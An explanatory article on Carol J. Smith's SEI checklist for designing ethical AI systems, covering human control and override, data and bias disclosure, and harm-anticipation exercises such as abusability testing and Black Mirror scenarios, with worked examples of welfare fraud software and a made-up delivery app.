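# Carol J. Smith's "Designing Ethical AI Experiences: Checklist and Agreement"

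## What the Checklist is and where it came from

"Designing Ethical AI Experiences: Checklist and Agreement" (the Checklist) is a brief document for teams that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Carol J. Smith, a researcher in human-machine interaction, wrote it, and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University published it as a PDF in December 2019. Team members use it together to try to imagine how their system could hurt people, state what the system will and will not do, and say who is responsible for it.

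Smith meant the Checklist mostly as a way to get people talking. In *What Can Carol Smith's Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us*, the podcast host Brian O'Neill (2020) asked what a team without designers could do, and Smith recommended the Checklist to help frame the conversations such a team needs to have. The questions she had in mind included how people control the system, when control passes between the human and the machine, where the data came from, and how the team will show users the biases in it.

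### The institute and the author

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center, a kind of nonprofit that does research for the US government under long contracts. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *About the SEI*, it is one of only ten such centers that the Department of Defense sponsors, and part of its job is to bring private-sector innovations into government. Carnegie Mellon has run it since its founding in 1984. When the Checklist came out, the SEI was working under a 2015 contract renewal, which Lynch's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute Contract Renewed by Department of Defense* put at $1.73 billion. The 2025 contract is worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence*.

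The funding explains why Smith often writes about "warfighters", but it does not make the Checklist military policy. Her publications from these years carry a notice that their views are not an official government position. Much of what she recommends applies just as well to chatbots and smart speakers, both of which she uses as examples.

Smith came to the SEI from user experience (UX) research, the study of how people understand and use a product. By March 2020 she had worked in UX for 19 years, including about five partly on AI. At the tire maker Goodyear, she studied how people managed giant mining vehicles. In 2017 she joined Uber's self-driving car unit, where she studied what future passengers would expect and what would make them trust the car. She also worked on what the cars' operators needed to know, especially what the car would do next, and on how to present the system clearly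 to its developers. This kind of work is called human-machine teaming, which means arranging work so that people and an automated system share tasks and each one's role and limits are understood.

The self-driving work also helps explain why Smith wants a team to sit down with a document early. Discussions of ethics and autonomous vehicles often turn to the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose on the spot which of two groups to hit. Smith told O'Neill that most of the real work is different, because a vehicle's designers can think about the accident long before it happens. They can ask where the vehicle should stop and whom it should notify when it does. Such decisions are easy to make at the start of a project, but she warned that some are hard to change later. She compared ethics to accessibility for disabled users, which teams also like to postpone and then find hard to add.

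Smith worked mostly on early prototypes at the SEI, and she acknowledged to O'Neill that this spared her the schedule pressure of a product team. She knew that pressure from earlier jobs, and she thought releasing after three weeks instead of two was worthwhile if the extra time protected people. Many managers would disagree, and Smith herself called ethics "a hard sell" to business. She expected many people to see the point only after lawsuits.

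### Many principles, few instructions

By 2019, many organizations had published statements about how AI ought to behave. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, includes documents from the Finnish software company Tieto, Intel, the British arm of PricewaterhouseCoopers, the Smart Dubai government office and an international conference of data protection commissioners. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group published its guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019.

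It was much less clear what a programmer should do differently in daily work. *Designing Trustworthy AI* (Smith, 2019) set out the thinking behind the Checklist. In it, Smith complained that the field had many discussions of ethics and trust but few frameworks to guide people while they built a system. The complaint was fair, though some guidance did exist, and Smith's own reading lists include a practical guide for designers and developers that IBM had published in 2018.

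In *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences*, an invited essay for UX professionals, Smith describes how good intentions can fail to reach the product. A developer needs pictures of faces to train a recognition system. He finds a data set online that is advertised as well regarded, looks through a sample, sees nothing wrong and uses it, perhaps after showing it to colleagues. The finished system then fails on people with darker skin. Nobody wanted that result, and the company may well have had a statement about fairness on its website. But no one was responsible for checking the data for diversity, and the team was too uniform for anyone to notice the gap by chance. This case is Smith's reconstruction of how such failures happen. She also cites a documented failure, Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and which the company eventually abandoned.

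In the slides for her talk *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*, Smith (2022) writes that the Checklist "bridges gap between 'do no harm' and reality". The slides illustrate this with responsibility, a principle that appears in a great many AI codes and that almost nobody objects to. Smith breaks it down into questions that a team can settle one by one: whether the system can explain a significant decision, whether a person can override, appeal or reverse that decision, and which tasks belong to the system and which to a human. A team can answer the first two with yes or no and the third with a written list. The slides offer no data on whether a team that has written the list then builds a safer product.

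### From the paper to the Checklist

The paper, "Designing Trustworthy AI: A Human-Machine Teaming Framework to Guide Development", came first. Smith put it online in October 2019 and presented it that November in Arlington, Virginia, at a symposium on AI in government and the public sector hosted by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. The Checklist was online by 20 December. On 9 March 2020 Smith explained the framework to a wider readership on the SEI's blog. In April the SEI released a podcast in which she discussed it, emphasizing diverse teams and systems that soldiers can trust (Software Engineering Institute, 2020). She later taught the material in talks and helped the Defense Department's innovation unit write its own guidelines for responsible AI.

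In the 2019 paper, the framework is called the "Human-Machine Teaming (HMT) Framework for Designing Ethical AI Experiences". By 2022 Smith was calling it a "UX Framework for Designing Trustworthy AI", but the four themes kept the same names.

Smith derived the framework from reviews of existing codes of ethics and of good practice in human-computer interaction and software development, so it combines what experienced people already recommended. This is a respectable way to write guidance, and little in the result will seem odd to a UX researcher. But reviewing codes shows only what their writers agree on, not whether following the advice prevents harm. The paper does propose that teams run usability tests, in which they watch people try the product, to check whether those people understand how the AI system works and whether the system complies with the framework.

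The four themes, as Smith explains them in her slides and in the interview with O'Neill, are these:

- **Accountable to humans.** People keep ultimate control of the system, and a person makes the final decision wherever someone's life, quality of life, health or reputation is at stake.
- **Cognizant of speculative risks and benefits.** The team works out ahead of time the good uses of its system, the malicious ones and the side effects nobody wants, and plans its response.
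- **Respectful and secure.** The system treats people fairly, collects no more data about them than it needs, and has security simple enough that users don't end up writing passwords on sticky notes.
- **Honest and usable.** The system always makes plain that it is a machine, and its makers are open about its limits, its known biases and the sources of its data.

The paper's abstract expresses the same content in six adjectives, "accountable, de-risked, respectful, secure, honest, and usable", where "de-risked" stands for the second theme.

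Teams still have to use judgment, and the themes can conflict. Smith gave O'Neill an example from military vehicles. Suppose a soldier loses control of one and it is about to crash. An automatic stop might save the people in its path, which is a reason to include it under the second theme. But it would also take the decision away from the human at a critical moment, and stopping may expose the crew to another danger. The framework does not rank the themes in a way that would settle the case. Smith thinks the team should debate such conflicts early, while there is still time to design around them.

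### Why a team adopts technology ethics first

In her slides, Smith tells readers to pair the Checklist with a set of ethical principles that the team has already adopted, which she calls technology ethics. In *Creating a Curious, Ethical, and Diverse AI Workforce* (2020), an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, she defines technology ethics as ethics designed specifically for the development of software and emerging technologies. She compares them to the code of medical ethics that physicians follow.

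Her usual example is the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which came out of a project at the Université de Montréal. Smith lists its ten principles in her slides. Three concern the individual: AI should serve people's well-being, respect their autonomy, and protect their privacy and intimate lives. Four concern society, namely solidarity, equity, the inclusion of diverse people and "democratic participation". The other three are prudence, responsibility and "sustainable development".

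Smith lets teams replace this list with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, or write their own, as IBM and Microsoft did. In February 2020, two months after the Checklist appeared, the Defense Department adopted five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

The choice of principles matters more than Smith's relaxed attitude to it might suggest. Three of the department's five words (traceable, reliable, governable) describe properties that an engineer can try to build into a machine. The Montréal list is much broader and covers the kind of society the machine will be part of. A team that starts from "democratic participation" or "sustainable development" has a reason to ask whether its product should exist, or what it will do to people who never use it. A team can still ask these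 questions if it starts from the five military principles, but it would have to think of them without help from the list.

Smith's argument for adopting a list of principles before the practical work begins starts with the people on the team. She thinks people with similar backgrounds and training tend to miss the same problems, so she wants teams to mix professions and life experiences. Such a team will imagine more ways for a system to go wrong, but it will also find it harder to agree, because its members share fewer assumptions about what counts as harm or whose interests come first. Common principles give them something to reason from. In the slides, Smith says that these principles help to "harmonize cultural variations", and in the War on the Rocks article she describes ethics as a bridge between differences.

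The principles are also meant to counter the pace of change and pressure from the industry. For example, a developer who wants another week to examine the training data can point to principles the whole team agreed to before the deadline was set, rather than relying only on their own concern.

A related idea is what Smith calls "explicit permission" to consider and question the full breadth of a system's implications. Many engineers are not used to raising ethical doubts at work, and a junior member may fear looking obstructive. Asking such questions takes less courage if the team has agreed in advance that they are part of the job. Smith writes that without that agreement, a team may unintentionally skip important discussions. Leaders have to make the permission real, and Smith's slides give them the task of establishing psychological safety, meaning that people can speak up without fear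 of being punished.

All of this is plausible, but it rests on Smith's professional experience. She reports no comparison between teams that adopted principles first and teams that went straight to the practical questions. The medical analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a physician who violates professional ethics can lose the license to practice, while most software developers have no such license. A development team that adopts the Montréal Declaration can later ignore it without consequences unless its employer or customer cares.

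Smith would probably grant much of this. She writes in the same article that adopting technology ethics "isn't enough to make AI systems safe", and she cites the mathematician Hannah Fry for the view that a diverse and inclusive workforce matters at least as much as an ethics pledge. She expects only that a team that agrees on the principles can then write clear directives about what its system may do. In her essay for UX professionals, she gives examples of what an organization might put in its code: humans will always be responsible for decisions about human life, there are lines the AI will not cross, and the organization will say how it tracks its own progress.

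## The commitments a team makes and who answers for them

Each theme contains a few narrower commitments about the system. Smith listed them in her January 2022 slides and revised some of the wording later that year in *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, a talk at a conference on AI in government. Most, such as "provide understandable security", are only a few words long, so the team has to decide what would satisfy them.

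Suppose a city welfare office wants software that flags benefit claims that look fraudulent, so that caseworkers can investigate them. The team would have a lot to decide. The theme of speculative risks mostly requires planning, but the other three themes affect both how the software works and how the office uses it.

### Control and final decisions

The first commitment under accountability is that people have ultimate control and are "able to monitor and control risk". At a minimum, someone has to see what the system is doing and be able to stop it. In *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences*, Smith says to stop the system when it does not act as expected and the people who made it are unsure why. If the welfare software flags twice as many claims as it did last week, someone has to notice and have the authority to switch it off without waiting for the vendor.

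An off switch also has to be easy to use. In her later talk, Smith borrows a rule from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that getting a system into a safe state should be easy and doing anything that could lead to a hazard should be hard. Smith also takes two questions from an article by Dekker and Woods on coordination between people and automation: how observable a system's behavior is, and how easily people can direct it, especially when they are busy and the situation is new. A team can test this by putting a caseworker in front of a prototype, simulating a bad day and seeing whether she finds the stop control in time.

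The team next commits to keeping humans responsible for final decisions about life, quality of life, health or reputation, which covers many decisions. A refused benefit affects quality of life and an accusation of fraud affects reputation, so the software may not refuse a claim on its own. Smith is stricter about judicial decisions and complex medical care, where she thinks organizations should avoid AI or use it only with extreme caution.

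The word "final" is difficult here. A caseworker who confirms two hundred flags a day with one click each formally makes every final decision. How much she really decides depends on how long she has for each claim, what she can see besides the flag, and what happens to her if she wrongly overrules the software. Smith's wording does not cover these conditions, so a team could comply on paper while giving the caseworker no real choice.

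### Explaining, overriding and reversing

The team promises to explain the system's "significant decisions" and to let people override, appeal or reverse them, but Smith does not define "significant". The word presumably covers more than the four areas above, since a person makes the final decision in those anyway. In her practice example, a home-delivery app, she lists control over notifications under this heading, which suggests that even minor decisions can count as significant.

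These protections help different people at different times. The caseworker can override a bad flag before anything happens, while the claimant can appeal only afterwards, and only if she has learned that there was a decision to appeal. How fully a decision can be reversed depends on what it has already caused. The office can pay the missing money three months late, but it can't give a family back the apartment they lost in the meantime. Catching errors beforehand matters more when a decision is harder to reverse.

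Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that people often conflate oversight with control, which makes it harder to design or evaluate systems that should stay under human supervision. They define control as operational, exercised in advance or in real time. By that definition an override is a form of control, but an appeal is not, because it comes after the decision. A good appeals process therefore isn't enough to show that people control a team's system.

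"Explained" is the vaguest of these commitments, because it leaves open who gets the explanation and how good it has to be. The claimant needs a reason she can dispute, such as a mismatch between the income on her form and her employer's figures. The caseworker needs to know how often such flags are wrong, and an engineer looking for a fault needs to know which inputs raised the score. A team could show everyone the same list of weighted factors and say it had explained the decision, though few claimants would understand the list. Explanation also conflicts with security, because a detailed public account of what triggers a flag would help people commit fraud.

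People who have an override may not be able to use it well. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) raises this doubt in its policy statement on AI guardrails. Organizations often expect people to use their own knowledge to make up for an AI system's biases, but HFES argues that AI makes this very difficult. Machine learning tends to hide the biases, so even the developers may not know about them. Users, who are usually not the developers, know even less about the limits of the system's training or the situations it suits.

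This argument comes from a professional society and doesn't include data on how often people override an AI system correctly, but it fits the welfare office well. If the software flags immigrants too often, each flag may still look reasonable by itself, and a caseworker who sees one claim at a time can't spot the pattern. Someone who counts the flags for each group could find it in an afternoon. So the override helps with odd individual results, but systematic bias calls for the monitoring that Smith lists separately.

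### Dividing the work

In her later talk, Smith gives some guidance on how to divide responsibilities between the system and people. She lists activities that people still do better, including judgment, responding to change, taking context into account, foreseeing downstream effects and recognizing bias. On this view, the welfare software could compare the figures on a form with other records, and the caseworker would judge whether a mismatch points to fraud or to a new job with irregular hours.

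The claim about recognizing bias seems to contradict HFES. Both could be right, because a person with the full data and time to study it can recognize bias much more easily than a user who sees a single case. "People will check for bias" is therefore too vague for a team's division of labor, which should specify who will check and what information they will have.

The division of tasks may also have to change from moment to moment. Smith gives the example of a semi-autonomous vehicle that meets an obstruction in the road. Her diagram of the event includes steps for identifying the problem, acting, explaining, handing off and assessing. The driver could not learn from a fixed list of tasks when the car's part ends, so the team also has to define what triggers the handoff and how the driver finds out that it is happening.

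A bigger gap is that "human" could mean almost anyone. In the welfare case, it might be the caseworker, her manager, the vendor's engineers or the claimant. For each task in the home-delivery example, Smith asks "System or Consumer?", so the responsible human could be the customer. Giving a task to the system also doesn't settle who answers for it when the system does it badly, since software can't be accountable to anyone.

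The Australian government's guidance on *Accountability* is more exact. It tells the user to identify one person responsible for how the organization applies the AI system's outputs, including any decisions based on them, another for monitoring the system's performance and safety, and a third for governing its data. It recommends that, where feasible, one person should not hold all three roles, and that the people chosen should be senior and skilled enough for the job. The welfare office could name its head of claims, an analyst and a data manager. A team using the Checklist could easily write down three such names, but Smith's wording about systems and humans does not prompt it to.

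### Data, security and reliability

Under "respectful and secure", the January slides call for respecting privacy and data rights, and the later talk adds "only collect what is necessary". To meet this, the welfare office would give a reason for each field on the claim form and drop any that nobody could justify.

A team can easily check whether security is understandable by watching people use the system. If caseworkers share a login because the official procedure takes too long, the team has not met this commitment, however strong the encryption is.

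Smith also calls for a system that is robust, valid and reliable. As testers use these words, a robust system is roughly one that keeps working under unusual conditions, a valid one measures what its makers think it measures, and a reliable one gives consistent results. The welfare software could be reliable without being valid if, for instance, it consistently flagged people as frauds for making mistakes on forms.

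In her essay, Smith says the system should be at least as accurate as a colleague doing the same task. This standard is useful because a team can measure it. The office could give the same five hundred old claims to the software and to experienced caseworkers, then compare both with what investigators later established. The result would hold only for a while, though. Smith gives the example of a system that tells breakfast cereals apart. A new cereal or a rebranding could appear before the team has finished. She says organizations must monitor AI systems constantly, particularly when they introduce new data, and the later talk specifies monitoring for bias, brittleness and shifts in the data.

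The theme also lists several values: humanity, ethics, equity, fairness, accessibility, diversity and inclusion. It is much harder to say when a system has met these. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, examined 100 documents and websites about AI principles and named the lack of metrics as one reason organizations fail to put principles into practice. Researchers had proposed some measures of fairness, privacy and robustness, but Tidjon and Khomh thought these were too few and did not capture the principles well. A team that wants to commit to fairness has to pick its own measure, such as the share of honest claimants in each group whom the software wrongly flags.

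With that measure, the commitments begin to conflict. To find out whether the software wrongly flags more immigrants than citizens, the office has to know who is an immigrant. The software may not need this information to look for fraud, so a strict reading of "only collect what is necessary" would keep it off the form. Leaving it out would remove the office's most direct way of finding the bias, and it would not make the software fair, because a system can pick up group membership from other details. Amazon's hiring tool, for example, marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges.

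Whether the office may collect the group data depends on what the data must be necessary for. If checking for bias counts as a purpose, the office may collect them, and it could keep them in a separate file that the software never uses and only a few analysts can open. Claimants would then have to trust the office with sensitive information, and some immigrants might reasonably prefer that it had no list of them. Smith's phrase supports either choice. The team should at least notice that it is making one, because otherwise the privacy and fairness specialists may each tick their own item without realizing that they disagree.

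### Saying what the system is and where it fails

The commitment to disclose that a system is an AI is probably the easiest to verify. A tester can start a chat or read a letter and check for a notice that people are dealing with a machine. But if the welfare software drafts a letter and a caseworker signs it after a quick look, the office has to decide whether to tell the claimant that software wrote the draft.

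The commitment on bias is more unusual because it accepts some bias. Smith holds that all systems have some bias and that complete objectivity is misleading. Bias can even be useful. A medical screening program might deliberately flag too many patients because missing a tumor is worse than ordering an extra scan. The goal is to reduce unintended or harmful bias and to be open about the rest. In January Smith wrote of showing awareness of "known and desirable bias". In the later talk she changed this to "purposeful bias" and added that the team should state the system's limitations and tell users about unfamiliar scenarios.

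Smith made a more important change to the goal of this openness, from "engendering trust" in January to "engendering calibrated trust" later. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much may misuse it, and people who trust it too little may stop using it even where it works. Under the January wording, a warning that makes caseworkers more suspicious of the software would look like a failure. Under the later wording, it would be a success if they had relied on the software too much before. A team could test calibration by checking whether caseworkers accept the correct flags and reject the wrong ones.

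A team can disclose only the biases it knows about, so the commitment to disclose them, taken literally, gives teams a reason not to look for more. Smith partly makes up for this weakness by asking teams to understand where their data came from, including why the data set's creators made it, how they collected it, what they left out and which uses they recommended. If a team publishes those answers, outsiders can look for biases it missed.

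Smith also tells teams to "overcommunicate" about problems, which could conflict with usability, the other half of the theme, because people tend to stop reading warnings that appear on every screen. The welfare office might do better with one plain sentence next to the flags that are most often wrong.

### Five questions for the team

The commitments are general, and Smith expects a team to make them specific by talking. In both talks she lists five difficult questions for the discussion:

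- what the team values
- whom the system might harm
- which limits the AI must never overstep
- how the system changes who has power over whom
- how the team will measure its progress

Forrester's *How To Fight Bias In Machine-Learning-Based Experiences* reports Smith's advice that team members should go through the Checklist individually before meeting to discuss it. This seems sensible, because if the manager speaks first, the others may never mention what they noticed.

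Smith leaves it to the team to turn its answers into commitments. In the welfare office, the first question might show that some people care most about stopping fraud and others about paying honest claimants on time. They could agree that payments continue while an investigation is open. With the second question, the team would probably identify claimants who struggle with the form's language and make mistakes that look like lies. The team might then commit to having someone phone the claimant before opening a fraud case.

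The third question is best answered with a narrow prohibition. Smith's essay gives "no human harm" as an example, but also says that systems incapable of any harm are rare. A team that adopted her example would break its promise almost immediately or have to pretend that small harms don't count. "The software never stops a payment" is less inspiring, but programmers can implement it and auditors can check it.

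Smith took the question about power from the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who argues that people should ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. This question can reveal problems that the other four miss. Even perfectly accurate fraud software would give the office more power over claimants, and it might also shift power from experienced caseworkers to a vendor who can adjust the threshold for a flag. The team could insist that the office set the threshold, or that claimants get help from an independent adviser when they appeal, or it could conclude that the office shouldn't buy the software. None of the commitments listed under the themes would require that last conclusion, since a system can be explainable, secure and honest and still give too much power to the people who run it.

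The last question is about what happens after release. The office might count wrong flags and successful appeals each month and agree in advance how many would lead it to suspend the software. Without an agreed number, people can keep delaying the decision to wait for more data.

### What the word "agreement" adds

Tidjon and Khomh's survey of 121 tools, laws, courses and other means of putting AI principles into practice includes the Checklist as one of six checklists. They say it contains "agreement topics", such as "we will design our AI system with the following ethical principle in mind" and "we value respect and security". These may be paraphrases, but they suggest that the document is written as a joint promise by the team. Unlike a checklist that one person uses as a private reminder, a joint promise gives each member the right to object when a colleague ignores it.

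The Checklist also uses the future tense, as do Smith's January slides, in which significant decisions "will be" explained. A team can agree to this on the first day of a project, before there is anything to inspect, which suits Smith's wish to have the discussion early. But ticking such a sentence records only an intention, whereas a statement such as "We have tested the explanations with twenty claimants" would require evidence. A team that uses the Checklist at the start would have to return to it before release and rewrite its promises as statements about what it has done.

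Some promises are also nearly impossible to break, because a team can design a system with a principle "in mind" and still produce something that violates it. Readers can also learn little about a product from its team's claim to value respect. Neither Smith's slides nor Tidjon and Khomh's description mentions a signature or who would sign. If only the developers agree, the manager who sets the release date is not bound, and neither is the client who may later want the software to stop payments automatically. A team that wants the agreement to hold under deadline pressure would do well to have the manager and the client sign it, along with the people it has named as responsible.

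Even then, an agreement with no consequences binds only people who are willing to keep it. DIRECT's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* (2025), a short form from a digital ethics team at the University of Rochester's medical center, goes a little further. Like Smith's document, it is meant to start conversations. But if a team answers "No" or "Unclear" to more than two items in any section, the form recommends pausing and contacting the center's ethics consultants. A single "No" on a critical safeguard, marked with an asterisk, should trigger an immediate pause. A determined project leader could presumably ignore these rules as well, but colleagues could point to them and contact the consultants.

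Smith claims less for her document. In her slides, she lists its purposes as driving conversations, reducing risk and unwanted bias, and supporting inspection and planning for harm. She told O'Neill that this work is very uncomfortable for many people, and that "if we're not asking the questions, no one else may ask them". This partly answers the complaint about enforcement, because a conversation can change a design even if nobody could have forced the team to change it, and a vague item such as "explained" may be enough to start one.

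An inspector has to compare the system with something definite, so the team must write down its specific answers and let someone outside the team read them. If the team promises that the software will never stop a payment, the inspector can check the payment records, but there is nothing comparable to check for a promise to value respect. Smith expected organizations to keep control of these matters for the near future, though she thought governments might eventually regulate them.

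## How a team looks for possible harms

One of Smith's four themes, "cognizant of speculative risks and benefits", is partly about identifying possible harms, since a team can promise to prevent only the harms it has thought of. A speculative risk is a harm that has not happened but that people can imagine. It could come from someone misusing the system or from effects nobody intended.

Smith's short slide notes amount to a procedure. The team starts by listing how people could use the system, for good purposes and malicious ones. Next it looks for unintended effects, which can hurt people even when everyone uses the system properly. It considers both from the perspective of frequently marginalized groups because, as Smith told O'Neill, a new product should not worsen situations that are already bad. Then it writes plans for dealing with what it found.

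In her later talk, Smith added "prevent potential harms" before the planning step. Under the earlier wording, a team could foresee a harm, write a good plan for responding to it and release the product unchanged.

### Planning the response

The team needs a mitigation plan for limiting a harm and a communication plan for telling people about it. Smith lists the questions these plans must answer in a few words each. Spelled out a little, they are:

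- Who can report misuse or abuse?
- To whom do they report it?
- Who can turn the system off?
- Who has to be notified?
- What are the consequences?

In *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences*, Smith frames the last question around the consequences of the shutdown itself, such as who loses access or service, rather than punishment for the abuser. If the welfare office switches off its fraud software, it has to check claims by hand or pay them unchecked, and it should decide which in advance. The essay also asks when and how the organization will remove undesirable data from the system.

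Smith's example of a missing plan is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. People deliberately taught it to post racist abuse. Smith thinks the team failed to anticipate this and so had no mitigation plan, although she concedes that outsiders know little about the team. Microsoft needed someone to watch the posts and someone with the authority to stop them quickly. It could have arranged this without predicting the particular insults, and it would have helped with other kinds of misuse too.

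### Two exercises

Smith told Forrester that teams spend too little time imagining problems, and that education in data science and AI overlooks the harm a system can do to individuals. She pairs the Checklist with two exercises to make up for this.

The first is abusability testing, in which a team works out how people could misuse its product or turn it against others. Smith credits the designer Dan Brown with popularizing it. Others were using the term around the same time. One example is Soltani's *Abusability Testing* (2019), a security conference talk by a former Federal Trade Commission technologist. Bell and PenzeyMoog's *Black Mirror Brainstorms* (2019), a workshop for designers, drew a comparison with penetration testing, in which security experts attack a computer system to find its weaknesses.

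The comparison is useful, but abusers often don't need to break into anything. Smith gave O'Neill the example of a couple who share the passwords to their smart thermostat and speakers. The relationship turns violent and the abuser moves out, but he can still make the house too cold or turn up the volume in the middle of the night. He has a valid password, so the security may be working perfectly. Turk and Hutchings, in *Spy-oT*, studied how people discover malicious uses of household devices and found that participants all focused on non-technical attacks, whatever their level of technical expertise. A team that leaves abusability to its security engineers could easily miss such attacks.

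Despite the name, the team doesn't need a working product to test. Members can do the exercise "on the couch", as Smith put it. They take a scenario, list the benefits, and ask what could happen if someone hacked the system, turned it off by accident or used its data to hurt another person. Smith's slides include a template by Anna Abovyan and Allison Cosby that directs attention to severe abuse and its consequences. They also suggest prompts for a group that gets stuck:

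- The electricity goes out.
- There is no WiFi or cellular signal.
- Someone has hacked you.
- Devices can charge themselves.
- How do people learn the system's status?
- Is there a back door?

In the second exercise, the team writes its own product into a new episode of *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology going wrong. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder invented the exercise for students. In *Black Mirror, Light Mirror*, published by How We Get To Next, she describes small groups taking an issue such as algorithmic bias or online harassment and imagining technology one step beyond today's. For example, software might detect from your social media posts that you are sick and send you medicine. If it were designed only to make a profit, it might calculate whether a depressed person is more likely to buy antidepressants or heroin.

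Fiesler then has the students discuss how to avoid that future. She pushes them to consider what the people building the technology could do, because it is too easy to say there should be a law. She also encourages a "Light Mirror" version in which the technology makes life better. In a variant Forrester describes, participants invent plot points, quotes and a movie poster.

The exercises overlap, but a story has an advantage over a list of abuses because its writers have to say what happens next. This can help them notice how a small fault becomes serious when another part of the system reacts to it.

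### SmartPackage, a worked example

Smith demonstrates the method on SmartPackage, a home-delivery app she made up. The app is meant to let customers easily track an expected delivery, send them an alert with pictures showing where the package is, and manage returns. Smith supplies the scenario and the questions but mostly leaves the answers to her audience, so the design changes suggested here are inferences from her framework.

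She starts with the customer's control over notifications and what the camera captures. The camera setting protects the customer, but a camera at the front door may also film neighbors and couriers, who have no access to the settings. A team that noticed this would have to revisit its commitment to collect only necessary data. The team might have the camera take one picture of the doorstep after a delivery and otherwise stay off.

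Smith then asks whether the system or the consumer should do each of four tasks: adding new purchases, adding new vendors, deciding when to send an alert, and deciding "how many to keep available" (presumably past deliveries or their pictures). A sensible division might have the consumer approve new vendors and let the system add purchases from approved ones. The team would write this division into its list of responsibilities.

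She asks who can see the shipments and their contents, who can see the pictures and the address, how they use this information, and how the product protects it. A thief would want to know that an expensive package has been on the step since morning, and so might a former partner who still has the password, as in the thermostat case. To meet its commitment to understandable security, the team could show the customer everyone who has access and let her remove anyone in one step.

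The team can also use the prompts to find other problems. If the signal fails, the customer hears nothing and may assume that nothing has arrived. An honest system would show her when it last had contact with the camera.

For abusability testing, Smith adds a feature that lets SmartPackage report delivery problems, then asks about its limits, its possible misuse, and the implications and risks. For example, a customer could falsely report a package missing to get a refund. The courier may then look like a thief, so the commitment that humans make final decisions affecting someone's reputation applies. The team could require a person at the delivery company to review the evidence before acting on a report, and let the courier dispute it.

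In Smith's *Black Mirror* episode, SmartPackage causes harm without any customer being dishonest. She designed it for one person, but several people in a household receive packages. The system starts to refuse the others' deliveries and reports them to the shipping companies as errors, which causes more frustration. Smith ends with "And then…" and leaves the audience to imagine what follows.

A group might continue the story with a shipping company that receives ten error reports, decides the address is unreliable and stops delivering there. One of the refused packages contains medicine. The refusals alone would be a nuisance, but the reporting feature also gives another company a record of them that the household can't correct.

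This affects several commitments. The people whose packages SmartPackage refuses are not its customers, so an override that only the account holder can use does not help them. To reverse a refusal fully, the team also has to withdraw the report from the shipping company. The mitigation plan's answer to "who can report?" has to include people without an account. The team should also be able to turn off refusals separately, so nobody loses tracking because of the fault.

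The team could go further and ask why SmartPackage refuses packages at all. Tracking and alerts do not require this feature, and a customer can return an unwanted package after it arrives. Dropping the feature would protect the household better than any appeals process, and it would be easy to do before anyone had built it.

### When to start and how much to do

Smith's advice to start early also applies to these exercises, and the first pass through the worst cases can stay at a high level. When O'Neill asked about early versions of a product, Smith made one exception for a simple click-through mock-up that tests whether anyone is interested, since it probably poses little risk.

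O'Neill also asked whether a team could first check for ethical issues and proceed normally if the software only handled a company's internal paperwork. Smith thought this was reasonable if the check was thorough. She said the main job for a low-risk system might be to build good software that is hard to hack. If a system holds information that identifies individuals, deals with the public or enters a field with known problems, she wants the team to do much more work to protect data and people and to plan for a shutdown.

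Smith's example of such a field is mortgage lending. Lending data contain the biases of earlier human decisions, and systems built from those data reproduce them. She called the idea that AI would get rid of these biases "nonsense".

These criteria are practical because a team can apply them without much imagination. SmartPackage would qualify for the fuller treatment because it photographs people's doorsteps and stores names and addresses, even though its makers might think it raises no ethical issue.

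### Harms that nobody on the team knows about

The results of the exercises depend heavily on who takes part, so Smith worries about teams whose members all have similar backgrounds.

Some evidence of this comes from classrooms. Klassen and Fiesler (2022), in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, interviewed 12 university instructors who had used the *Black Mirror* exercise or something similar. The instructors liked it and said students found it fun. But one, a former UX designer, warned that people who speculate rely heavily on their own experience. When her colleagues had to imagine a user, they almost always imagined a middle-class white person.

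The students' stories fit this warning. Gender came up several times, including in a story about stalking, but none of the specific examples instructors described involved race. Most instructors said they had few students of color. This is suggestive, though it rests on what a dozen people remembered and chose to mention. The instructors had also already chosen to run such an exercise, and one of the interviewers' co-authors had invented it, so the instructors' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how many real harms it helps people find.

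Smith's first recommendation for finding harms is to build teams that are more diverse in disability and social status as well as race and gender. She told O'Neill that someone who has been stalked will think of more ways to abuse a thermostat than someone who has never feared for their safety. She warns that adding one or two people from other backgrounds to a uniform group is not enough, because the majority will tend to dismiss what they say. An instructor in Klassen and Fiesler's study also saw that minority students sometimes held back their views to avoid standing out, which is another reason for leaders to establish the psychological safety Smith asks for.

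Even in a safe team, it can be unfair to expect people with painful experiences to supply examples of harm. One instructor worried about asking students to imagine secret police using facial recognition when some of them might come from places where the police already did. User research, which Smith also recommends, can take some of this burden off colleagues. She wants "curiosity experts", her term for psychologists, anthropologists, UX researchers and others who study human needs, to find out how people will really use the system and in what conditions. She also wants the team to have direct access to people who know the field.

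Smith supports the case for diversity with the broader claim that diverse teams focus more on facts and process them more carefully. She cites Rock and Grant's *Why Diverse Teams Are Smarter* (2016), a *Harvard Business Review* article that summarizes other people's research. In one experiment, 200 people served on six-person mock juries that were either all white or had four white and two Black members. They watched a video of the trial of a Black defendant accused of crimes against white victims. The mixed juries brought up more facts, made fewer factual errors and were more likely to correct them.

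Diverse groups also did better in two other experiments. In simulated stock markets in Texas and Singapore, people in ethnically diverse groups were 58% more likely to price stocks correctly. In the other experiment, three members of a fraternity or sorority discussed a murder case for five minutes before a fourth person joined them. Groups were more likely to identify the right suspect if the newcomer came from a different house, although they felt less confident in their answer.

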